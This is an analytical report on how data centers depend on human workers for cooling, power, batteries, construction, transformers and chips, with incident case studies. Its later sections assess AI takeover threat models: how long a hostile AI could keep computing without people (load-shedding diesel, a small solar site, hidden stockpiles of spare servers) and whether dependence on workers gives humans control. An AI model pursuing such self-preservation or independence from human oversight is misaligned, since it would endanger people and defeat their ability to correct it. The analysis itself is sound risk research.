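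If each of the three daily visits took eight hours of labor, the site would need about six full-time technicians for routine upkeep, plus enough people to cover nights. John Booth, a consultant interviewed by Data Center Dynamics, says that three people is normal for a night shift and that many data centers use outside contractors who promise to arrive within four hours. In Sydney, the manufacturer's technicians arrived in under three hours, which was fast for a contractor but still too late to protect the data halls.

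So far, robots have done more inspection than repair. Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, can walk a set route through an industrial plant, photograph gauges, find hot equipment with a thermal camera and listen for leaks. It could take over a technician's inspection rounds in a mechanical room, and it is useful where old equipment has no sensors. In a new building, fixed sensors can collect most of the same information continuously.

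No company appears to have shown a robot repairing a data center's cooling equipment. A robot could probably press a reset button on a chiller, since Meta is already testing an arm that switches servers off and on, but a remote reset would be simpler and faster. Replacing a pump is far harder. A technician has to close the valves, drain the pipe, unbolt a machine that may weigh hundreds of kilograms, align the new one with its motor, refill the loop and let out the trapped air. An owner can put off that job by installing more spare pumps, which is probably cheaper than developing a robot to do it.

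## Keeping the power on

Servers and spare pumps both need electricity, and a fault on a power line miles away can cut them all off at once. Even a very short voltage drop can do harm. Google Cloud (2026) traced a cooling failure at a Dutch data center to a three-millisecond drop and the breaker trip that followed.

### The first few minutes

When the grid voltage falls, electronic switches move the servers onto UPS batteries within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, which lasts 17 milliseconds in the United States. If the voltage recovers, most battery systems return to the grid by themselves. If it doesn't, a controller starts the diesel generators, synchronizes them with each other and transfers the load to them. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon's cloud business who was giving his own views, says that nobody using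 the computers notices this sequence.

Some sites have large uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 MW each, and others put a small one in every rack, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. Diesel rotary systems use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries to carry the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Operators typically have to move the load back to the grid manually afterwards.

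In October 2026, this sequence failed at a London data center that houses Google's servers. The site had two feeds from its main utility, a standby connection to a second utility, and a bank of generators. A quarterly generator test had turned up problems, so staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, leaving feed A to carry the whole site (Google Cloud, 2026). At 6:53 a.m., an underground cable on feed A failed.

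The controller should have started the generators, but its voltage sensors were on the utility's side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live. It detected normal voltage and sent no start signal. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors.

The batteries lasted about seven minutes. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked the command because of the same false reading. They then switched the site to the standby connection, which needs a manual transfer. Power from it was available at 7:54 and reached the data halls at 8:20. Most customers waited until early afternoon for service to return, because thousands of storage devices had stopped without warning and engineers wanted to be sure the data was intact.

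An AI system with full access to the controller might have found the error and forced the generators to start. But it would have had only seven minutes, and the site's breakers use key interlocks, which normally require someone to carry a key from one breaker to another. Google has since corrected the program. Its on-site crews practice their emergency procedure twice a shift, including starting the generators and switching supplies by hand before the batteries run out.

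Maintenance made the London site vulnerable that morning, as it did a site used by the AI cloud company Nebius in March 2026. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* attributes the outage there to planned work by its power provider. The site was running on a temporary power setup when the work went beyond the announced plan and interrupted the supply several times over a few hours.

### Two days of diesel

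Once the generators are running, the site needs fuel. Suppose that the example site has 60 generators of 3 MW each, ten more than it needs, and 2 million liters of diesel (all invented figures). A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, so at full load the site would use

150,000 × 0.27 = 40,500 liters an hour

and the fuel would last 49 hours. After that, the site would need 972,000 liters a day. A large road tanker carries about 34,000 liters, so that means 29 deliveries a day, or one every 50 minutes. In a regional blackout, hospitals, phone companies and other data centers would want the same tankers, and fuel depots need electricity to fill them.

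Software can stretch the fuel by switching servers off.

| Load | How long the stored diesel lasts | Tankers needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MW (the whole site) | 2 days | 29 a day |
| 75 MW | 4 days | 14 a day |
| 15 MW | 3 weeks | 3 a day |
| 1.5 MW | 7 months | 2 a week |

At 1.5 MW, only about 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs could run. An AI system that needed no more than that could wait out almost any blackout without a fuel delivery. The engines might not need an oil change before the fuel ran out. If each can run for 250 hours between changes, 60 engines taking turns could supply 1.5 MW for more than a year and a half.

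All this depends on the fuel reaching the engines. Google Cloud describes a site where one system stores the diesel and another pumps it to the generators. In June 2020 the pumping system failed, and some generators began to run out of fuel although the tanks held enough.

### Getting back onto the grid

Backup power can work as planned and still leave work for people. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Automatic breakers tried several times to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting no more than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of data center load, ten times the load of the example site, left the grid because the data centers' own controls switched it to backup power. The utility didn't disconnect any of it.

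Some of these controls count voltage dips. In a typical setting, three dips within a minute move the site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it manually. The third dip that evening came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW, or 84 percent of the total loss, dropped off then and stayed off for hours. NERC doesn't say exactly how much load had to be reconnected manually, but 1,260 MW is a reasonable estimate, because NERC attributes most of the loss to the counting scheme and diesel rotary systems usually need a manual transfer too.

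"Manual" may only mean that an operator clicked a button, which a program could also do. But if nobody switched the example site back to grid power, it would use up its two days of diesel and shut down even though the grid was working.

A larger case followed on July 22, 2026, in northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., says that about 3,800 MW of data center load disconnected after a single line failed. Losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage on the grid, which caused more data centers to disconnect. PJM's control room reduced generation and had the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

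The data centers didn't need to disconnect from the grid, because its own protection had already cleared the fault their controls reacted to. Savalia wants companies to stop using schemes that hold a site on backup power for hours. US regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards for such loads, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through voltage dips. Even without robots, these changes could largely remove the need for people to reconnect data centers within a few years.

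### When the batteries are the problem

On March 29, 2025, Google's us-east5-c zone near Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power, and the batteries failed in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that should have kept the servers running until the generators took over. Generators normally feed the servers through the UPS, so starting the generators doesn't help much if the UPS has failed. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* reports that engineers learned of the outage at 12:54 p.m. Pacific time. By 2:49 they had bypassed the failed UPS and restored power from the generators.

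Most services came back quickly after that, but some needed more manual work, and the outage lasted just over six hours. Google also promised to audit systems that hadn't switched over automatically. It isn't clear how much of those two hours went into physical work, because some UPS bypasses have motorized breakers and others need an electrician at the cabinet. Better battery monitoring might have prevented the failure, though somebody would still have had to replace the battery.

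On the evening of September 26, 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion batteries at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon when a spark from one battery set a fifth-floor server room on fire. The center had kept the batteries in the same rooms as its servers, but decided to move them to the basement after a 2022 fire at another Korean data center.

According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), state auditors found that the contractors had illegally passed the job down to two firms that weren't registered for electrical work. Those firms' workers took battery racks apart without fully cutting the power, and the cable ends weren't properly insulated. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) adds that an official had refused a fire safety inspection five months earlier because the server rooms were a security zone.

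The automatic fire suppression system released its gas, but the system was ineffective, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Staff didn't cut the power to the room before firefighters arrived, and they asked the firefighters not to use water. The fire took almost 22 hours to put out completely. According to The Independent, firefighters carried out nearly 400 battery packs, and officials shut down the other servers because the fire had damaged the cooling and power systems.

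*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives the timeline of the recovery. The fire burned out one server room, but all 709 government systems in the building stopped. Crews restored the air conditioning on the lower floors within a day and a half, but cleaning dust out of rooms and storage machines on the fifth floor took another three weeks. By mid-November, 693 systems were running again. The other 16 moved to a data center in Daegu, and the last of them came back on December 30, 95 days after the fire.

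Software could have shut the servers down sooner and more carefully, but it couldn't have carried the burning batteries out or cleaned the rooms. Without firefighters, the building might have been a total loss. The accident wouldn't have happened that night if nobody had been working on the batteries. But lithium-ion batteries can also catch fire on their own, and these would have kept ageing beside the servers.

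### Work between emergencies

Most manual work on a power system happens while the grid is working normally. If nobody does it, the neglect may go unnoticed until the next grid failure.

| Task | Typical frequency | When a site would miss it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-running generators | Monthly, with larger tests each quarter or year | At the next grid failure | Site staff and contractors |
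| Replacing UPS batteries | About every 5 years (lead-acid) or 10 to 15 (lithium-ion) | At the next grid failure | Specialist contractors |
| Testing and filtering stored diesel | Once or twice a year | During a long outage | Fuel contractors |
| Changing generator oil | Every 250 to 500 running hours | 10 to 20 days into an outage | Engine technicians |
| Inspecting and resetting a tripped breaker | After an electrical fault | At once, if the breaker has no backup | Electricians |
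| Replacing a large transformer | Rarely | At once, if there is no spare | Heavy-lift and high-voltage crews |

Batteries probably take the most labor. If one lead-acid battery can supply 5 kilowatts for the few minutes needed, the example site would have 30,000 of them. If each lasts five years, about 16 would need replacing every day, though contractors would normally replace whole groups at once. Each battery can weigh as much as a large bag of cement. Lithium-ion batteries need replacing less often, which is one reason owners accept the fire risk.

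Generators deteriorate without anyone noticing, because a dead starter battery or a blocked fuel line shows up only when the engine has to start. If each generator developed such a fault once in five years on average and nobody tested or repaired the generators, 49 of the 60 would still start after one year, almost enough for the whole site. After two years, 40 would start, enough for 80 percent of the load. As with servers, this loss is gradual if software can match the load to the power available. A fault in the shared controller, like the one in London, would disable all 60 at once.

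A motorized breaker can open and close on command, but after a serious fault, a lockout device often keeps it open until someone resets it by hand, so that an electrician checks for damage before restoring power. An owner could install a remote reset, at the risk of sending current into a damaged cable or a person. Electricians already use remote-controlled machines to pull large breakers out of their cabinets from a safe distance, but someone has to attach the machine first. No one seems to have shown a robot replacing UPS batteries in a working data center.

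### The people who run the grid

In March 2020, the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the grid for a state of nearly 20 million people, feared that COVID-19 would spread through its control rooms. To prevent that, fewer than 40 employees, including support staff, lived in its two control centers for weeks.

But their work was mostly at screens and on the phone, and thousands of others still had to run power plants, trim trees and repair lines. The United States has roughly 120,000 power-line workers, more than twice the number of plant operators and grid dispatchers combined, and utilities bring in tens of thousands of workers from other regions after a major hurricane. Directing a grid takes few people, as the New York crew shows, and it is also the work AI could take over most easily, since computers already do much of the second-by-second balancing.

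Some power plants need far more people than others. The figures below are rough industry norms and exclude contractors brought in for major overhauls.

| Plant | Typical permanent staff | Same ratio for 150 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor, 1,000 MW | 500 to 800 | 75 to 120 |
| Large gas plant, 600 MW | 25 to 35 | 6 to 9 |
| Hydroelectric station | From nobody on site to several dozen | Depends on the station |
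| Solar farm with batteries, 600 MW at noon but about 150 MW on average | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Gas turbines at a data center, 150 MW | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The last row is an estimate based on shift work. Staffing two posts around the clock takes about ten people, and the turbines also need mechanics, managers and electricians. A data center that generates electricity on site therefore depends less on the utility's workers and more on its own. It still depends on the pipeline company, and its gas turbines need a major inspection every one to three years of continuous running.

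A nuclear plant beside the data center has similar limits. It shuts down for refueling every 18 to 24 months, which usually requires hundreds of extra workers, and the data center needs another source of power until the plant restarts.

### If the workers stopped

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI system would probably not survive if it killed the people who run the power plants, but doesn't estimate how long the electricity would last. Others reply that hydroelectric and nuclear plants can run for weeks or months unattended, that solar panels last far longer, and that an AI would need only one working site to rebuild from.

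The reply is most convincing for hydroelectric power. Companies run many of these stations from distant control centers, with nobody on site, and a large reservoir can hold months of water. If remote control still works, a station could realistically run for weeks or months, though it might eventually stop because debris has blocked its intake or a fault needs a reset by hand.

Nuclear reactors hold enough fuel for more than a year and regularly run that long without stopping, but with operators on duty day and night. In the most common type, operators regularly dilute the boron in the cooling water to compensate for burned fuel. If they stopped, the reactor would slowly cool and lose power over days or weeks. Many equipment faults also shut a reactor down automatically, and losing grid power can too. Restarting it requires people, and while it is shut down it still needs electricity to cool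 its fuel. Software could take over the dilution, so it is plausible that a reactor could run for weeks without people, but no commercial plant has tested this, and there is much less support for months.

A modern gas plant can run for days with little attention, but its fuel supply depends on wells and pipeline compressors, some of which run on electricity. In Texas in February 2021, freezing weather and power cuts disabled gas equipment, which reduced the supply to power plants and worsened the electricity shortage. Coal plants probably stop sooner, often within a day or so, because people have to keep moving coal to the boilers and clearing ash.

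Solar panels need no fuel and lose only about half a percent of their output each year. But most solar farms have inverters (the electronics that turn the panels' output into alternating current) that need a live grid to follow. If the grid goes down, they switch off, even in full sun. Newer grid-forming inverters, usually combined with batteries, can keep a local network running without the main grid.

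Some versions of the reply also include radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium and last for decades. The one on NASA's Curiosity rover produced about 110 watts when new, so powering a single modern GPU would take roughly ten of them.

Without workers, the grid would fail well before its most durable plants. It has to match supply and demand from second to second, and each plant that stops puts more strain on the rest. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds, even though the grid was fully staffed. Operators restored most of it by the next morning, using connections to neighboring countries and hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would last without workers, but days to a few weeks seems a fair guess. A bad storm could cut that to hours. Good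 control software could keep parts of the grid running longer, especially around hydroelectric stations.

So AI Impacts is probably right about the public grid, and the reply is right that some individual sites could outlast it. How much that helps an AI system depends on how much computing it needs and whether its site can disconnect from everything else.

### A small site with its own solar panels

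Eighty-three of the example site's servers, with 664 GPUs, would need about 1 MW. A solar farm in a sunny region produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so 4 MW of panels would cover the yearly total. A winter month with half the usual sunshine would require 8 MW of panels, on about 50 acres.

To run through a 16-hour night, it would also need 16 megawatt-hours of batteries, which fit into a handful of shipping containers. Three days with almost no sun would take 72 megawatt-hours. The site could manage with much less if software reduced the load when clouds were coming, or stopped computing at night. The software would have to act before the batteries were empty, because a site without power can't always restart itself.

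A solar-powered site would need no fuel deliveries. If 5 percent of its inverters failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77 percent would still work after five years. A site with many small inverters would lose power gradually, and it could include spares from the start. Storms, fires and dirt on the panels would add to the losses, but running for a few years without human help still doesn't look impossible.

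The same design is much harder to build for the whole example site. It would take 1,200 megawatts of panels on about 7,000 acres, comparable to some of the largest solar farms in the United States, and 2,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a single night. An AI company that wanted to train large models this way would need construction crews for years and a permanent staff afterwards.

A small solar site could therefore have power for years without grid workers or fuel deliveries, but it would still need working pumps and servers. After two years without repairs, its panels would produce about 99 percent of their original power, while only 37 percent of its servers would be running at the middle failure rate used earlier.

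## Building sites and supplying parts

New servers come from factories on several continents, and building new halls takes thousands of construction workers. A finished data center can run for years without those workers, though the example site would need replacement parts within weeks or months. A halt in construction would mainly hurt a company or an AI system trying to add computing power.

### Sixteen months from bare land to a working hall

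OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented large builds. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the schedule from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Each of the eight buildings holds 103 MW of computing equipment and cost about $3.9 billion, apparently including the chips, for a total of $31.2 billion.

Developers first secure land and permits and ask the utility for power. Crews then level the ground and pour a concrete slab, and ironworkers and roofers put up the shell. The fit-out takes the most skilled labor. Electricians install switchgear, batteries and overhead power bars, while pipefitters weld and flush the coolant pipes. Racks often arrive from the factory with the servers already inside, so technicians roll them into place and connect power, coolant and fiber. During commissioning, engineers test the building under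 load, often with large heaters that draw as much power as servers would, and cut the grid supply to check that the generators start.

The durations in the table are rough industry norms, and the stages overlap.

| Stage | Main trades | Usual duration | Building 1 at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Surveyors, engineers, lawyers | 6 months to 2 years | Project team formed around February 2024 |
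| Grid connection | High-voltage electricians, line crews | 1 to 7 years, mostly waiting | 200 MW substation already there, expanded in 2024 |
| Slab and shell | Machine operators, concrete workers, ironworkers, roofers | 6 to 9 months | Land clearing under way by the end of May 2024 |
| Electrical and mechanical fit-out | Electricians, pipefitters, sheet-metal workers | 6 to 10 months | Chillers in place by late June 2025 |
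| Rack installation | Technicians, cable installers | 1 to 3 months | First racks in June 2025 |
| Commissioning | Test engineers, electricians, controls technicians | 2 to 4 months | Running by late September 2025 |

Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to full operation. The existing substation saved a long wait. Construction Digest also credits the way three main contractors divided the job and kept the mechanical and electrical design in-house. Epoch AI estimates about 16 months for Buildings 3 and 4 as well, so experience seems to have helped the crews build more halls at once, but not finish each one sooner.

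A data center takes one to three years to build, but the power plants and transmission lines that supply it can take around a decade. That estimate comes from Andreas Schierenbeck, who runs the equipment maker Hitachi Energy, in Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*. Abilene avoided part of this delay with ten gas turbines of its own.

### Twenty builders for every permanent job

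About 6,000 people were working at Abilene when Texas Standard reported on the site, which was due to have about 300 permanent jobs. The developer, Crusoe, cites 7,000 tradespeople a day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

No public source gives the total labor, but if an average of 4,000 people worked there for two and a half years, the campus took roughly 10,000 worker-years, or 1,250 per building. With a planned total of 1,200 MW, each building would draw about 150 MW, the same as the example site. The example site's permanent crew of 30 to 240 people would need between 5 and 42 years to do as much work as one building took.

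Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will need builders for much longer. Its cost rose from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in less than two years, according to Fortune (2026). Red River Radio's *Even During Construction of Meta's $50 Billion "Hyperion" for Emergence of Superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan for up to 11 buildings and ten gas power plants. In *One Year In* (2025), Meta reported 3,700 construction workers so far and expected a peak of 5,000 by June 2026. After the expansion, Louisiana Economic Development put the peak at 7,500, compared with about 1,000 permanent jobs.

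That is fewer builders per permanent job than at Abilene, probably because Meta is spreading the work over more than a decade. KPEL, a local radio station, reports that the company expects the whole site to be running by 2036. The parish has 20,000 residents, so many of the workers have to come from elsewhere.

AI companies usually replace their chips after about five or six years, so Meta will probably be refitting Hyperion's first halls before it opens the last ones. Hochtief, the parent company of the contractor Turner, says Turner was already fitting out the interiors of the first buildings when Meta announced the expansion.

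### A shortage of experienced workers

The US construction industry needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026, about 4 percent of the construction workforce, according to Associated Builders and Contractors' *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*. The number comes from a model of hiring needs, not a count of vacancies. The association wants more work visas and training.

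The association's estimates of how many new workers construction needs have been falling. NCCER's *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026) gives 546,000 for 2023, 501,000 for 2024, 439,000 for 2025 and 349,000 for 2026. ENR's *Construction's Labor 'Relief' Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* attributes the latest drop to slower building. Data centers are still hiring electricians and mechanical tradespeople, so a weak market for houses or offices doesn't necessarily make these workers easier to find. Ma (2026) reports that the association expects the number to rise to 456,000 in 2027.

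Deloitte reports that more than half of the workers needed in 2027 would replace people who retire, and that training a skilled construction worker typically takes 18 to 24 months. An apprenticeship for a licensed electrician takes four or five years.

Technology companies have started paying to train workers. In June 2026, Meta announced a training program that is free for participants and guarantees every graduate a job, with a first-year budget of $115 million. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) lists Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas as the pilot states. The partners are the property firm CBRE and Associated Builders and Contractors, which also publishes the shortage estimates. The same week, Google announced $50 million for training through 14 unions and four trade associations, according to Axios' *Google launches $50 million skilled worker initiative* (2026).

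Meta's course lasts five weeks (Munis, 2026, *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job*). That may be enough time to learn to install fiber or assist a pipefitter, but not to become a high-voltage electrician. An earlier Meta program for fiber installers received 35,000 applications in seven days, so many people seem willing to do the work, but experienced workers who can supervise them are harder to find.

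A Jefferies analyst quoted by Utility Dive in July 2026 named labor shortages and local opposition as the main constraints on growth in data centers' demand for power. He still expected data centers to connect to the grid faster in the coming years, "but not without hiccups".

### What robots do on a building site

Robots have had their clearest success in data center construction drilling holes in floors. Workers need thousands of holes in the slab to anchor server racks and the frames that hold pipes and cables overhead. According to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026), late or inaccurate drilling delays the crews that install racks, power bars and cooling equipment.

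DEWALT, a tool brand owned by Stanley Black & Decker, and August Robotics began selling a robot for this job in July 2026. In a year-long pilot with a large technology company, it drilled more than 230,000 holes, up to ten times faster than usual. Stanley Black & Decker (2026) reports that the robot was 99.97 percent accurate, which would mean about 70 misplaced or badly drilled holes. It also reports that the robot saved 190 weeks in total across 26 construction phases, or about seven weeks per phase. No independent test has confirmed these numbers.

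A rough calculation suggests that the time saving is plausible. Each phase had about 8,850 holes. If one person needs five minutes to measure and drill a hole, two people would need nine weeks to drill them all, and a machine ten times as fast would need one week. But the saving in labor is tiny. The two people would work 740 hours in total, about a third of a worker-year, while a building at Abilene may have taken 1,250 worker-years. On these figures, the robot replaces about 0.03 percent of the labor. Even with ten times as many holes, the share would be only 0.3 percent.

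Machines that dig and haul are also becoming autonomous. Mining companies have used driverless trucks since 2008, and start-ups such as Built Robotics and Bedrock Robotics have developed systems that let excavators work without an operator. Earthmoving suits robots because the machines already exist and errors of a few centimeters rarely matter. But earthmoving takes up only the first months of a build and employs far fewer people than the fit-out.

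Electricians and pipefitters do much of their work above their heads, around other crews, in buildings that change every day. Drawings don't always match what earlier crews installed. Data Center Frontier expects robots to mark floors, fasten anchors and inspect finished work next. None of those jobs involves pulling heavy cable or welding pipe, and no company seems to have shown a robot doing a whole electrical or mechanical fit-out.

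Owners can also reduce labor on site by ordering parts of the building from a factory. Manufacturers deliver complete electrical rooms, with switchgear and batteries already wired, and pump units with pipes and valves attached. The site crew then lifts each module into place and makes the final connections.

Prefabrication moves much of the labor off site without eliminating it. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on site, and prefabrication moves 40 of them to a factory, where the same work takes 30. The site needs 40 percent less labor, but the whole job needs only 10 percent less. A strike by local electricians would do less damage, but a strike at the factory could stop several sites at once. In the longer run, prefabrication does help automation, because a factory repeats the same steps indoors with good lighting, and robots already work well under those conditions.

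### Waiting for transformers, turbines and chips

A finished building can stand idle for lack of equipment. Large transformers are a common cause of delay, partly because manufacturers build many of them to order and workers still wind the copper coils largely by hand. Power Magazine gives average waiting times for transformers from a 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, and pv magazine (2026) cites a longer maximum wait from PwC analysts. Utility Dive and S&P Global report what GE Vernova and Siemens Energy told investors about gas turbines.

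The evidence is weaker for memory and for chip packaging, the step that joins a GPU to its memory. It comes from a newsletter by michaelhly and from SoftwareSeni, a company blog that quotes executives of two memory makers.

| Part | Waiting time or order book | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks on average | Mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
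| High-capacity transformers | Up to 4 years | May 2026 | pv magazine |
| GE Vernova gas turbines | Taking reservations for 2031 | July 2026 | Utility Dive |
| Siemens Energy gas turbines | Sold out until fiscal 2028 | 2026 | S&P Global |
| GPU memory from SK Hynix and Micron | All 2026 production sold | 2026 | SoftwareSeni |
| Chip packaging | Slots reserved 52 to 78 weeks ahead | 2026 | michaelhly |

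Buyers spend most of this time waiting for manufacturing to begin. By October 2026, GE Vernova had orders and reservations for 122 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova*. Filling them would take about six years at its present output of 20 GW a year, or about four years at the 30 GW a year it plans to reach by 2030.

Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers expect transformer supply to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. Yury Dvorkin, who led the study, says that utilities have to outbid other buyers, including data center developers who can pay extra for faster delivery, and that this raises households' electricity bills.

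RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid projects, which generate their own power on site, need many of the same scarce components as grid-connected ones. In scenarios that RAND calls illustrative, disruptions to the supply of grid equipment would reduce the capacity available in 2030 by 7 to 31 percent.

All this affects new sites much more than existing ones. Suppose the example site has four large transformers and needs three, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that one fails is about 4 percent a year. The site would then wait about two and a half years for a replacement, and the chance of losing another transformer in that time is about 7 percent. So each year, the chance of a failure that eventually leaves the site with fewer than three is only 0.3 percent. With no spare, the chance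 would be 3 percent, and a single failure could cut the site's power by a third for years.

Chips have also become a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says factories can't make enough advanced processors and memory for the data centers that companies want to build. It names the N3 production process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as one of the biggest constraints.

Repairs use a small part of this output. If each of the 17 daily faults at the example site used up one GPU, the site would need about 6,200 replacements a year, or 6 percent of the GPUs it has. A second site of the same size would need 100,000. In an ordinary shortage, a manufacturer could easily supply GPUs for repairs and delay the expansion. An existing site would run short of replacements only if production stopped altogether.

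### How long a stock of servers would last

If production stopped, the site would have to rely on the equipment it had in stock. Buying 1,250 extra servers, a tenth of the number it runs, would cost about $350 million at the server prices of Colossus, on which the example site is modeled.

If those servers are already in racks and connected, software can use them as spares without any hand repairs. The stock then lasts

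1,250 / 17 = 74 days

at 17 permanent losses a day. But a server that fails usually has only one broken part. If technicians or robots took the working parts out of dead servers and used them for repairs, the site would run out much later. In the worst case for the stock, every fault destroys a GPU. The spare servers contain 10,000 GPUs, so at 17 a day they would last 588 days.

| Use of 1,250 spare servers | 5 faults a day | 17 faults a day | 48 faults a day |
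|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whole servers, with no hand repairs | 8 months | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Reuse working parts from failed servers | 5.5 years | 19 months | 7 months |

The site would run at full strength until the stock ran out, then start to shrink. Hand repair makes the stock last eight times as long, a strong reason to have technicians or capable robots even when no new parts are arriving. The gain would be smaller with NVIDIA's GB200 systems because technicians can't replace their GPUs individually.

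Replacing whole servers for a year at the middle rate would take about 6,200 spares, half as many servers as the site runs. No ordinary owner would buy that many, because new chips would soon make the spares outdated. An AI system preparing to do without suppliers might want them anyway, but such a large purchase would be hard to hide while companies are competing for chips.

### What the people in chip factories know

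A stock of parts eventually runs out, so an AI system would need to make chips to keep running indefinitely. Cotra and Lee disagree about how hard that would be without the people who do it now. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Lee's reason is tacit knowledge, which is what workers know from experience but have never written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem. He believes similar knowledge exists throughout the economy.

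Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI systems on this work while the experts still do it, because automating it would be profitable. Or AI systems could become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. He says most routine tasks in a chip factory are probably automated already, and people are there because machines sometimes need fixing. Replacing them would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps open new factories faster is valuable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that a shortage of trained workers already holds back American plans to make more chips at home. Lee agrees that companies will try to automate the work.

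TSMC's first factory in Arizona supports both of them to some extent. The company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Evidently TSMC's own written instructions weren't enough. But the knowledge moved to a new country within a few years, and people who learned it from colleagues could also demonstrate it to a machine.

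In Lee's thought experiment, the experts disappear before anyone has recorded what they know, while Cotra's first reply assumes years of preparation, so both could be right. Restarting the factories could well take decades if the workers vanished today, but the loss might matter much less if AI systems had already spent ten years watching and doing the same work.

How fast anyone can learn by trial and error depends on how long each trial takes. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months to make. If a fault showed up only in finished chips, and finding its cause took 20 attempts in sequence, the search would last five years. Engineers shorten such searches by testing single steps and running many variations in parallel. AI systems could do the same and analyze each result faster than people can, but they would still have to wait for the chips to be made.

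The profit motive to automate is weaker for the many small suppliers behind a chip factory. Collier asks who would train an AI on each of their specialized jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of these jobs, as language models learned to write both code and essays from the same broad training. If she is wrong, a chip factory that ran without people could still stop for lack of a valve or chemical that only a few workers elsewhere know how to make.

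## Whether dependence on workers gives people control

People who make chips, run power plants and replace GPUs could in principle refuse to do that work for an AI system they distrusted. The simplest argument from physical dependence, which doesn't require anyone to refuse, is that an AI that killed everyone would itself lose, because it would have killed the people who keep it running. AI Impacts makes this argument in an essay responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

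### What killing everyone would cost an AI

The essay rests on four assumptions:

1. The AI has long-term goals and has to keep running to achieve them.
2. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, and can't get them without people.
3. It can't be sure of doing this work itself until it has practiced.
4. People would notice the practice.

AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but says it would also have less reason to kill everyone. An AI that overestimated its own abilities would be more worrying, because it could make a mistake fatal to itself and everyone else, and its dependence on people would not deter it.

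The second assumption is sound today, although the AI might have more time than the essay's word "suicide" suggests. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of GPUs at five to seven years. At the middle failure rate used earlier, about 1,000 of the example site's servers (8 percent) would still work after five years without repairs if power and cooling continued. An AI on a site with its own electricity could therefore have years to rebuild the chip industry, but it would have to do so without any of the people who know how the industry works.

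According to AI Impacts, better robots would still need practice, because most people have capable hands and still have to learn a trade. It also thinks people could detect an AI making its own chips much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. That seems right if the factory is secret, but companies already want to automate chip making, so an AI could get much of its practice openly, at its owner's expense.

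Timothy B. Lee relies more on what people would do. In Understanding AI, he wrote that there were "few if any robots with the agility and manual dexterity" to repair power lines or replace failing servers. In the discussion below the essay, someone who appears to be Lee describes an AI with a trillion dollars that wants to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. The same commenter recommends keeping AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure, instead of trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI.

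This argument is strongest when an AI tries to build something new and unusual. It is much weaker for a data center that already has its permits and staff, because technicians replace GPUs without asking to meet the chief executive.

### Ruling over people instead of replacing them

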